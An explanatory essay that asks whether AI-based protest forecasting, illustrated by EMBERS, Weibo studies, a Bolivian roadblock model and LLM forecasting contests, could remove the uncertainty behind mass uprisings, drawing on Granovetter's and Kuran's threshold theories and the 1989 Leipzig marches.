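# Whether machine prediction of unrest removes the uncertainty that makes mass protest possible

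## How hidden discontent becomes mass protest

Mass protests have repeatedly brought down governments that looked secure a few weeks earlier. Social scientists since the 1970s have explained this by arguing that people who dislike a government keep quiet while they think they are alone, and protest when they see others doing so. Computer systems now forecast unrest from news reports, social media and economic data, and police can search records of people's connections for likely organisers. These tools could let a government step in before a protest grows, removing the surprise on which past uprisings depended. People would then lose one way of removing rulers, which adds to a wider fear that AI could keep a ruling group in power indefinitely.

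### Leipzig, autumn 1989

The communist government of East Germany, the German Democratic Republic (GDR), faced one mass revolt in its first decades. About 500,000 people took part, in June 1953, and the state put them down by force. East Germans then held no mass demonstrations for thirty-six years, as the political scientist Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*

Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met on Mondays at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that about 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for an open country with free people. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* dates the start of the regular marches to 25 September and describes church premises as the one relatively protected place where people could first voice their anger. Lohmann reports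 that crowds came out on thirteen Mondays in a row from that date. More than 300,000 people marched on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year the GDR no longer existed.

The crowd grew from 1,200 people to 300,000 in nine weeks, doubling about every eight days. Private discontent can hardly have grown 250-fold in that time, even in a summer when thousands were leaving for the West. The crowd grew because more people became willing to show their discontent. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) follows forty-two Monday demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991. It concludes that the marches made public some of what people had kept hidden about the regime, and that the regime could not survive this exposure. On this reading, the later marches dwindled because they had less left to reveal.

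### Thresholds

The standard account of such growth comes from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It gives each person a threshold, which is the number or share of people who must already be taking part before that person joins. At that point, the person begins to think the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. Joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one member. An instigator has a threshold of zero, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100 per cent.

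Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

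The general rule fits on one line. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60 per cent are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share of people with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. Call this share F(r), where r is the share rioting now. Growth stops when F(r) first equals r, because the people already out are then too few to bring out anyone new. A protest cascade grows in this way, as each person who joins makes it safer or more worthwhile for others to join. How far it spreads depends on how the thresholds are distributed, so an observer who measured only the average level of anger would judge the two crowds in the square equally likely to riot.

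The example exaggerates how much one person matters, because exactly one person has each threshold. In a city of half a million, many people would share most thresholds, and one person is likely to be decisive mainly at the start, when the numbers are small. But the surprising results do not depend on the artificial spread of thresholds, since Granovetter also got them from a normal distribution. A more serious limit here is that nobody in the simple model ever leaves the crowd, so it cannot account for arrests. Everyone in it also responds to the total number of participants, as though each person could see the whole crowd.

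### Why people hide what they think

Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) asked where they come from when the crowd's target is a government. He started from preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. The best-known illustration is the Czech dissident Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer, which Helbing quotes at length in *Mentos Regimes*. The greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. He has no interest in the slogan, but everyone else displays one and refusing could bring trouble. His sign then helps convince his neighbours that the street is loyal.

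Kuran's model gives each person a private position x, from 0 (wholly with the government) to 1 (wholly with the opposition), and a choice of which side to back in public. Backing a side brings rewards that grow with its visible support. Backing a side one dislikes costs something in integrity. With S for the share of people expected to back the opposition, a person comes out against the government when

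F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, f is the social reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public stand gets closer to their private one. The formula leaves out the person's effect on whether the regime survives, because one person among millions changes too little to matter. People in this model therefore decide based on what will happen to them personally.

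Kuran's example of a society of ten people, as Helbing sets it out, shows what follows. Listed by how many open opponents each person needs to see, the thresholds are:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

One person opposes the government openly and the rest wait. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad encounter with the authorities, and that threshold falls to 1:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

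Now the second person joins the open opposition, then the third, and so on until nine have joined. The tenth needs to see ten and does not join. A drop in one person's threshold from 20 per cent to 10 has raised open opposition from 10 per cent to 90. Some of the nine may privately have preferred the government all along, but they switch because holding out alone has become more dangerous than joining.

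A government in the first of these situations looks very safe. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) wrote that East Europeans, by hiding their antipathies, gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility". The aura protects a government by keeping would-be opponents at home, but it also conceals how little might bring the government down. In an earlier paper, Kuran measured this vulnerability as "revolutionary potential". He subtracted the jump in expected opposition needed to set off a revolution from the share of the population that would change sides in one, then divided the result by the largest shift possible. In one of his examples, expected opposition must jump past 50 per cent, after which actual opposition settles at 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.3. In another, expected opposition need only pass 20 per cent, after which everyone changes sides, so the potential is 0.8.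 Open opposition is zero in both societies, so an observer who counted protesters could not tell them apart.

Kuran concluded that a rise in private discontent can help create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one. In a third example, a fifth of the people fully support the opposition, but nobody protests because the penalties for going first are too high. In his ten-person society, one citizen's growing discontent is enough to set off mass protest, but only because someone else is already protesting. For a forecaster, this means the same rise in discontent can have no effect or lead to mass protest, depending on who is already protesting.

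Kuran's evidence that people hid so much discontent is largely that revolutions surprised observers and even their own leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In December, Khomeini's aides were still trying to arrange another place of exile for him, for when his permission to stay in France expired. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported "nothing serious". Concealed discontent would produce such errors, but so would poor intelligence work.

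Testimony gathered after a regime falls is weak evidence of how much hidden opposition there was. Kuran himself expected that once the old regime had gone, people would claim to have opposed it earlier than they had, because it was prudent to do so. Lohmann raised a similar problem with a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents taken at the end of 1990. The respondents already knew that the protests had succeeded, and she called the scope for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". It is therefore safer to say that hidden opposition existed in 1989 than to say how large it was.

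Comparisons between countries give some support to the idea that silence protects regimes. Helbing analysed about 2,000 country-years of authoritarian rule and estimated roughly 1.5 protests a year per million people in the most closed states, against 5.6 in those that just missed counting as democracies. The variables explained only about a tenth of the variation. He had a simulation, but no comparable measurements, to support the further claim that protests in closed societies, though rarer, spread faster and grow larger.

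Marches matter so much partly because they help create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose every shopkeeper on the greengrocer's street despises the slogan and suspects that the others do too. They all leave the sign up because none of them can be sure that the others, who are just as unsure, will act on what they think. A crowd in the middle of Leipzig goes a long way towards creating the common knowledge that a leaflet read alone in a kitchen cannot, since the people in the crowd see it and also see one another seeing it.

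Who protests may also matter. In Lohmann's account, as Helbing summarises it, onlookers learn more from an ordinary person who turns out than from a committed activist, because they expect activists to protest whatever the public mood. Helbing was not fully persuaded, and pointed to Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring of 2011. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with the political scientist Mounk, Kuran said that dozens of earlier self-immolations had led to nothing, but that this one was on video and enough Tunisians recognised their own lives in it.

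### Who is uncertain about what

Several kinds of uncertainty are involved, and not all of them help the protesters. A government may not know how many people are discontented, when they will act, or who will lead them. Citizens do not know these things about one another either.

In Iran, the extent of discontent was hidden. When the Shah founded a new party, four years before his fall, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, and Kuran reports that many of them resented having to. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. A better count of the discontented would have given him reason to worry, but it would not have revealed when an uprising would start, which can depend on coincidence. The Russian dynasty fell within four days of 23 February 1917 (by the old Russian calendar), when several events coincided in Petrograd. Rumours of a food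 shortage had filled the streets with queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women workers left their factories early to march for Women's Day.

The leaders of a revolution can be hard to identify in advance. In May 1978 the Empress of Iran asked, "who is this Khomeini?", and the Petrograd rising had no tightly organised leadership for the police to find. In other revolutions, according to Kuran, leaders publicise hidden discontent, persuade people that another order would suit them better, and raise the rewards of joining. A government that could identify such people early could act against them.

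Each of these gaps in a government's knowledge helps protesters, because the state cannot send police to a square it is not watching or detain an organiser it has not noticed. Citizens' ignorance of one another mostly hinders them. As Kuran explained to Mounk, the first person to speak out cannot know whether there will be a second, and the second cannot know whether there will be a third. If no fourth joins them, the regime can arrest all three. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to get around this problem by changing what the public believes about how widespread anti-government feeling is. The model has one equilibrium (a stable pattern of mutually consistent choices) in which revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not.

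Lohmann worked out a case in which ten people can overturn a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each knows her own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and success is worth 1 to everyone. Each joins if the chance that her own participation tips the balance is greater than her cost. This yields three equilibria, in which a given person joins with probability 0, about 0.036 or about 0.282. The chance that the regime falls is then zero, about half a per cent or about 57 per cent. The three equilibria differ only in what people expect of one another. So even a forecaster who knew everyone's private grievances could not tell whether these ten will revolt without also knowing what they believe about each other.

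Ignorance among citizens sometimes helps an uprising. Khomeini worked hard to create the impression that an overwhelming majority opposed the Shah before he could have known whether one did, and a public with accurate figures might have been harder to convince. Better information about a revolution's prospects can also frighten people. *Never out of Now*, which compares surveys from before and after the Arab Spring, reports that criticism of the government fell in some authoritarian countries afterwards. The proposed reason is that a revolution seemed more likely to succeed, so people who feared what might replace the regime became more careful about criticizing it.

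A ruler who wants to stay in office therefore wants to learn what the public thinks while keeping the public from learning it. Communist governments tried to do both. Kuran's *Now out of Never* records in a note that every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of opinion research carried a warning that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Machine prediction could serve the same purpose far more effectively. It would reduce the government's three kinds of ignorance and, if the results stayed secret, leave citizens as ignorant of one another as before.

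### The claim as a chain

Whether prediction really can protect a government in this way depends on four things, all of which have to be true:

1. Discontent leaves traces that a government can read, even when people hide it.
2. The traces give warning before the onset, meaning the first surge of a protest wave.
3. The government acts on the warning.
4. The action stops the cascade without causing another.

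A chain of claims like this can be unlikely as a whole even when each claim is plausible. If each of four claims had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 40%.

Kuran's theory directly challenges the argument's first step. Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, attribute the surprise of revolutions to the fact that key determinants of the decision to join are unobservable, and Kuran had predicted in 1991 that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. The reply is that "unobservable" meant hidden from informers and pollsters. A man who applauds at the parade may still reveal his discontent through what he searches for, whom he messages and where he takes his phone. Even so, signs of discontent don't measure his threshold for joining a protest, which depends on the penalties he expects and what he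 thinks others will do. These expectations can change overnight, sometimes because of what the government has just done. In Kuran's reading, the process began in France and Iran largely because repression loosened.

Preventive repression stops a protest before it happens, for example by detaining organisers or closing a square. Suppression is the use of force or arrests against a protest already under way, as in East Germany in 1953. A forecast matters most for preventive repression, since nobody needs one to see a crowd that has already formed. But in a model by Slantchev and Matush, prevention makes political action harder for everyone, including the ruler's supporters, and under some conditions it emboldens opponents.

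The ten-person society shows why prevention tempts governments and how it can go wrong. Suppose the police know every threshold in the second list, which ends with nine people in opposition. They can prevent that outcome by detaining just one person. If they detain the person whose threshold is 0, nobody protests. If they detain the person whose threshold is 4, the protest stops at four people, because the next person is waiting for five. But suppose the society has the first list of thresholds, where the protest would have stopped at one person, and a false alarm leads the police to rough up somebody whose threshold is 2. If that lowers the person's threshold to 1, the police have caused the nine-person protest.

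## How protest forecasting systems work and how they score

Prediction can protect a government only if discontent leaves readable traces early enough to give warning. An unusually long public test of this began in November 2012, when a system called EMBERS started forecasting protests in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. A team led from Virginia Tech built it with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. EMBERS used only openly available data and ran day and night without human intervention. It emailed each forecast immediately, and analysts at MITRE, a separate research organisation, scored the results. Forecasting protests before they happen is a much harder test than fitting a model to past ones.

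### From messages to warnings

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the four stages of the EMBERS forecasting system. The first, ingestion, collected tweets, news and blog feeds, public Facebook event pages, exchange rates, and counts of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. It took in about 15 gigabytes a day, and by early 2014 the archive held about 3 billion messages.

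The next stage, enrichment, prepared this text for the forecasting models. Software identified the language, reduced words to their dictionary forms and picked out the names of people, places and organisations. It also converted vague dates into calendar dates. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a tweet from 10 June 2014 about getting together "on Friday", which the software converted to 13 June. The software got just over 80 per cent of dates right.

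Locations were harder to identify. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, so the software also used Twitter users' profiles and the places they mentioned. News articles often name several places. For one article about a planned student march in Venezuela, the software gave Caracas a confidence of 0.42 and a municipality mentioned in passing 0.26, so it issued the warning for Caracas.

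Five models then made forecasts independently:

- The planned-protest model searched for announcements. It looked for a phrase about organising a protest in the same sentence as a future date.
- The volume-based model was a regression, which estimated the probability of unrest in a country from daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates, Tor use and databases of political events. The method dropped any predictor that added little.
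- Dynamic query expansion began with a few words such as "protest" and "march". It collected tweets containing them, added the words most distinctive of those tweets, and repeated the process until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which no fixed list of keywords was likely to include.
- The cascades model followed a topic on Twitter from one user to that user's followers, then to their followers. It used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the chance of a protest the next day.
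- The baseline model ignored current events. If the same combination of place, weekday, type of protest and type of protester had occurred at least twice in three months, it forecast another.

The cascades model comes closest to Granovetter's account of how protest grows, although posting a tweet usually involves much less risk and effort than joining a march.

The last stage, fusion, merged duplicate warnings and filled in missing details with those most common in the past. If a model named an improbable city, fusion could replace it with a more likely one nearby. It also held back warnings that seemed likely to score badly, and its operators could adjust how many it let through. The system issued about 40 warnings a day.

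Each warning gave a probability, a date, a city, the group expected to protest and the type of event, meaning the reason for the protest and whether it would turn violent. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a warning that people from the business sector would protest violently in Caracas on 18 February 2014 over economic policy.

None of these fields recorded the size of the crowd, so a march of 1,200 people and a march of 300,000 would each count as one event. In Leipzig in 1989, even the baseline model would soon have predicted marches on Mondays, but it could not have predicted that they were about to become too large for the state to stop.

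### What counted as a correct forecast

MITRE's analysts compiled a monthly catalogue of protests from newspapers. Under the basic rules that Ramakrishnan and colleagues set out, a warning could match a protest if both were in the same country and the predicted date was within seven days of the real one. The warning also had to go out before the day on which a newspaper reported the protest. An optional stricter rule required the two locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. A computer then paired warnings with protests, one to one, in the way that gave the highest total quality score:

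quality = date score + location score + type score + group score.

Each of the four parts is scored from 0 to 1, so a perfect warning scores 4. The date score falls by a seventh of a point for each day of error. The location score is a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The type score is a third of a point each for forecasting unrest at all, giving the right reason, and correctly forecasting whether there would be violence. The group score is 1 if the group is right and 0 otherwise.

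A warning that is three days off on the date but otherwise correct scores 4/7 + 1 + 1 + 1, or about 3.57. A second warning, with the right date and country but the wrong state, reason and group, scores 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0, or about 1.67. Under the basic rules, the second warning can still count as a success when calculating precision (the share of warnings followed by an event) and recall (the share of events preceded by a warning). In a country with protests almost every day, a warning about almost any city had a good chance of matching an event.

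EMBERS's lead times can overstate how much notice police would have had, because they were measured from the warning to the first news report rather than to the protest itself. If a warning went out on the morning of a march and newspapers covered the march the next day, the lead time was one day, but police would have had a few hours' notice.

For the probabilities, EMBERS used a version of the Brier score, which many of the later studies also use. The Brier score for one forecast is

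(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. As Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out, someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. EMBERS subtracted the Brier score from 1, so that higher was better.

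### Targets and results

IARPA set targets for the end of each year of the programme. *EMBERS at 4 years* gives them alongside the results:

| Measure | Month 12 target | Month 12 result | Month 24 target | Month 24 result | Month 36 target | Month 36 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
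| Quality (out of 4) | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Every year, EMBERS easily beat its lead-time target but missed its quality target. It was better at forecasting that a protest would happen than at getting all the details right. Its final probability score of 0.88 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.12.

Between months 12 and 24, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A system that issues fewer warnings, but ones it is more confident in, will usually show this pattern. The balance between precision and recall also differed between countries. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report, every recorded protest in Brazil had a matching warning, but fewer than half of the warnings matched a protest. In Paraguay, every warning matched a protest, but about a third of the protests had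 no warning.

As a baseline for judging these figures, the researchers built a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality than this model under the basic rules and 1.0 higher under the 300-kilometre rule. In 2013 it issued nearly twice as many warnings that were right in every detail. Its advantage was nearly half a point in months with major uprisings, but in an ordinary month such as November 2013 the simple model did about as well.

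The scores of the five separate models also suggest how repetitive protest is. In the month reported, the baseline model averaged 3.0 on quality, the same as the cascades model and slightly higher than the other three. Its score is somewhat inflated because it issued warnings only for kinds of protest that had recently recurred. A government would also learn little from a forecast that recent protesters will probably return. EMBERS was more useful when protest departed from its usual pattern, although it missed the initial rise of Brazil's protests in June 2013.

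### Why announced protests are easier

EMBERS succeeded in large part because organisers usually announce protests in advance. A large crowd is more persuasive than a small one, and people can't join unless they know where and when to go. *Capturing Planned Protests* examined the background of 288 protests and found advance communications about 225 of them, or 78 per cent. Only 49 were clearly spontaneous, and the evidence on the other 14 was inconclusive.

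To find announcements, the team started with four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) and combined them with verbs such as "organise", "prepare" and "announce". Software then parsed sentences containing these nouns and a future date to generate further phrases for an expert to check. The final lists had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. Other words could appear within a phrase, so "plan protest" would match "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". Only tweets with at least 20 retweets could produce a warning.

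In March 2014, under the stricter 300-kilometre rule, this model on its own had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.51 and an average lead time of 4.08 days. It therefore predicted about half of all recorded protests in ten countries that month by looking for people who had said in public that they would protest. The model also produced about 68 per cent of EMBERS' warnings during the Brazilian protests of June 2013.

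News and blogs were the best source of announcements, with a recall of 0.35 against 0.15 for Twitter and 0.03 for Facebook, and they also gave the most notice. *EMBERS at 4 years* reports a similar pattern for the whole system. When the team removed social media, recall fell by 33 per cent, but lead time rose by 30 per cent and precision by 79 per cent. With social media alone, recall fell by only 14 per cent, but lead time fell by 55 per cent. Social media therefore helped EMBERS find more protests, and traditional media gave it more notice of them. The rise in precision is hard to interpret because, if it is a relative change, the full system's precision in this test can't have been above 0.56, far below the 0.87 it reached at month 36.

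Some evidence comes from a more repressive setting. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) describes a study by Weber and colleagues of Egyptian tweets during the Arab Spring. The study tested several possible predictors of protest, including the general volume of political talk, and found significant support for only one, a rise in posts that explicitly referred to future protests.

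EMBERS is good evidence that computers can read public plans, but weak evidence that they can detect the hidden discontent the theory describes. Organisers who announce a march have already decided to risk speaking out, so finding the announcement doesn't require access to anyone's private views. Nor does it show how many people will come. The 78 per cent figure also comes from countries where protest is lawful. Where the police arrest organisers, more of the planning is likely to happen in private, where a system restricted to open sources can't detect it.

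### Chinese protests on Weibo

China offers a test under censorship. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They estimated that these made up about 95 per cent of all posts on the site. They compared the posts with 545 large protests, strikes and clashes that Radio Free Asia, a US-based broadcaster, covered between 2009 and 2012.

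Posts about unrest increased before the events. On an ordinary day, users in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) published an average of 2.5 posts containing strike-related words. The day before a strike they published 48. For protests the average rose from 4.4 to 54, and for anti-Japanese demonstrations from 4.5 to 925. To check for errors in the dates, the researchers ran the same comparison on coal mine accidents, which nobody could have discussed in advance, and found no increase the day before.

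They then tested a simple alarm that flagged a prefecture for the next day whenever a user there published a post with one of the keywords. They ran it on 316 prefectures from 2010 to 2012, choosing strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations because censors were less likely to have removed posts about them. The alarm flagged 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations.

That is a recall of 88 per cent for strikes and 98 per cent for the demonstrations, but the strike alarm flagged 104,241 of the 346,020 prefecture-days (one prefecture on one day) in the data, or about 30 per cent. Only about one flag in 900 came before a strike in the data. A randomly chosen prefecture-day had about a one in 2,700 chance of a strike, so a strike was about three times as likely after a flag, but still very unlikely.

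Qin and colleagues proposed having people read the flagged posts. They read the strike-related posts for the 100 busiest prefecture-days in about two hours. At that rate, reading the posts for all the flagged days would take about 2,080 hours, or roughly one person's working year to cover the whole country for three years. In those 100 prefecture-days they found 23 strikes from their data and 14 that Radio Free Asia had not reported, so the alarm's true precision is higher than one in 900.

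The main weakness is that the researchers calculated how long the reading would take, but not how many of the 115 strikes a reader would have recognised the day before. In a random sample of 1,000 posts with strike-related words, 178 described a strike in progress and only 5 concerned a future one. Among 1,000 posts with words for violent conflict, one concerned a future event. Some of the rise on the day before an event may therefore come from unrest that had already begun.

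Protests against chemical plants in Chengdu and Maoming show how much advance notice matters. In 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May. The city government saw the call, turned the weekend into working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people turned up, compared with more than 10,000 at a protest over the same issue in Kunming that day. The following year, around midnight on 29 March, internet users noticed that an online encyclopedia had changed its hazard rating for the chemical paraxylene from low to high. Hundreds of people gathered in Maoming the next morning, and tens of thousands later joined them. A forecasting system that needs a day's notice would have had little chance of predicting the Maoming protest.

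Posts that warn officials of a protest can also help it spread. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024), a later study covering 2009 to 2017, found that Weibo had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from city to city, despite strict censorship.

### Roadblocks in Bolivia

EMBERS is now more than a decade old, and researchers have since replaced many of its keyword lists with language models. Hlatshwayo and Redl, cited by Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, tried to look further ahead, using hundreds of social and economic indicators to forecast unrest a year in advance. The most reliable predictors were past unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones.

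The Bolivian researchers' own study, from July 2026, applied newer methods to roadblocks, a common form of protest in Bolivia. It used official road records and 386,884 news items to estimate the probability that protesters would block at least one of six major routes on a given day. The study tested forecasts for one to seven days ahead on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026. For each forecast, the researchers trained the model only on earlier data.

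In their main model, a statistical program called Prophet estimated weekly and yearly patterns in past roadblocks. A language model converted each headline into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged these lists for each day, giving more weight to headlines about road conflict. Another program combined the Prophet estimates and the daily averages into a probability.

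When forecasting one day ahead, this model had an AUC of 0.677. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen day with a roadblock than to a randomly chosen day without one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model's Brier score was 0.220, an improvement of 10.9 per cent on the 0.247 for a forecast based on seasonal patterns alone.

The seasonal model is a weak baseline, however. There were roadblocks on about 40 per cent of days, so a constant forecast of 40 per cent would have had a Brier score of about 0.24. That is better than the seasonal model's score, and the news-based model improves on the constant forecast by less than a tenth. SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the record of past roadblocks, had a next-day AUC of 0.704, which is better than the news-based model's, and almost the same Brier score (0.223). A road blocked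 one day is often still blocked the next, and a model can forecast that without analysing any text. Headlines alone were of little use, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.51.

The news-based model gave more accurate probabilities than SARIMA at every forecast horizon, as measured by Brier score, and from three days ahead SARIMA did worse than a constant forecast. But SARIMA had the higher AUC at seven days, 0.606 to 0.578. So the headlines made the forecasts less overconfident, though they did not clearly make them better at telling dangerous days from safe ones.

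Anyone using such a model has to choose a cutoff, the probability above which a forecast counts as a warning. With a cutoff of 39 per cent, the next-day forecasts predicted 78 per cent of roadblock days, and 51 per cent of the warnings were right. A warning every day would have been right about 40 per cent of the time. Raising the cutoff to 60 per cent made 66 per cent of the warnings right, but the model predicted only 20 per cent of the roadblock days. The researchers chose the lower cutoff using the same days on which they tested it, so it would probably do a little worse on new data.

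EMBERS reached a precision of 0.87 with up to seven days' leeway and hundreds of protests a month to match, while the Bolivian model's forecasts had to be right for one particular day. These numbers therefore don't show that forecasting has got worse since EMBERS.

### Forecasts for whole countries

Other systems cover much larger areas and longer periods, and most forecast armed conflict. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues contrast EMBERS with two earlier US government projects, the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System and the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. Early systems of this kind typically forecast events such as rebellions and domestic political crises by country and month.

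ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh created ConflictForecast, which uses the changing mix of topics in news reports to estimate a country's risk of armed violence over the next three or twelve months. They withhold forecasts of protest. Governments and aid agencies can use systems like these to see which countries are becoming more dangerous, but police can't use them to predict which public square will fill with protesters on a particular day.

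### Language models as forecasters

Each system above needs historical data on the kind of event it forecasts. A large language model can take a question in ordinary words, search the news and return a probability. If it does this well, a government could ask about any city, group or date without building a special system.

Two language models did badly in an early test of conflict forecasting. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries. In 210 cases from countries that English-language media rarely cover, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation every time. In 120 cases from heavily covered countries, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, so it missed all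 five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

A simple regression using eleven facts about recent violence, without the country's name, did better than both Llama and GPT-4o. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, was 0.40, against 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. Giving the language models recent counts of conflict events lowered their overall scores. But the test used old models that couldn't search. They received a country's name and a date, and in effect had to answer from general impressions of the country.

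Newer systems take many more steps to produce a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model search the news independently and each produce a forecast. Another copy looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A statistical correction then moves the final forecast away from 50 per cent, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

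The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events. ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems with groups of superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, it takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and generates others from databases, including one that records armed conflicts and protests. Lee and colleagues report that in the summer of 2024 the superforecasters had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.096. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.122, about the same as the general public's combined forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of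 0.017, or about a year of progress.

The Bridgewater system had by then matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although it did slightly worse than the market on a harder set of 1,610 questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended this finding to several systems. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

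Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compared improving machines with a fixed human record. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from spring 2026, also pointed out that superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on prediction-market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI.

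Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thought by August 2026 that language models were close to competing with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had argued that they could not.

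As of December 2026, the best AI systems forecast world events about as well as teams of professionals. The bigger change for a government may be the lower cost. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. An interior ministry could ask a model the same question about every city in the country every morning, which no human team could answer.

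These contests don't test everything that ministry would need. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first, among the abilities that researchers still have to test. A government deciding whether to close a square needs this kind of forecast to compare what will happen if it closes the square with what will happen if it doesn't.

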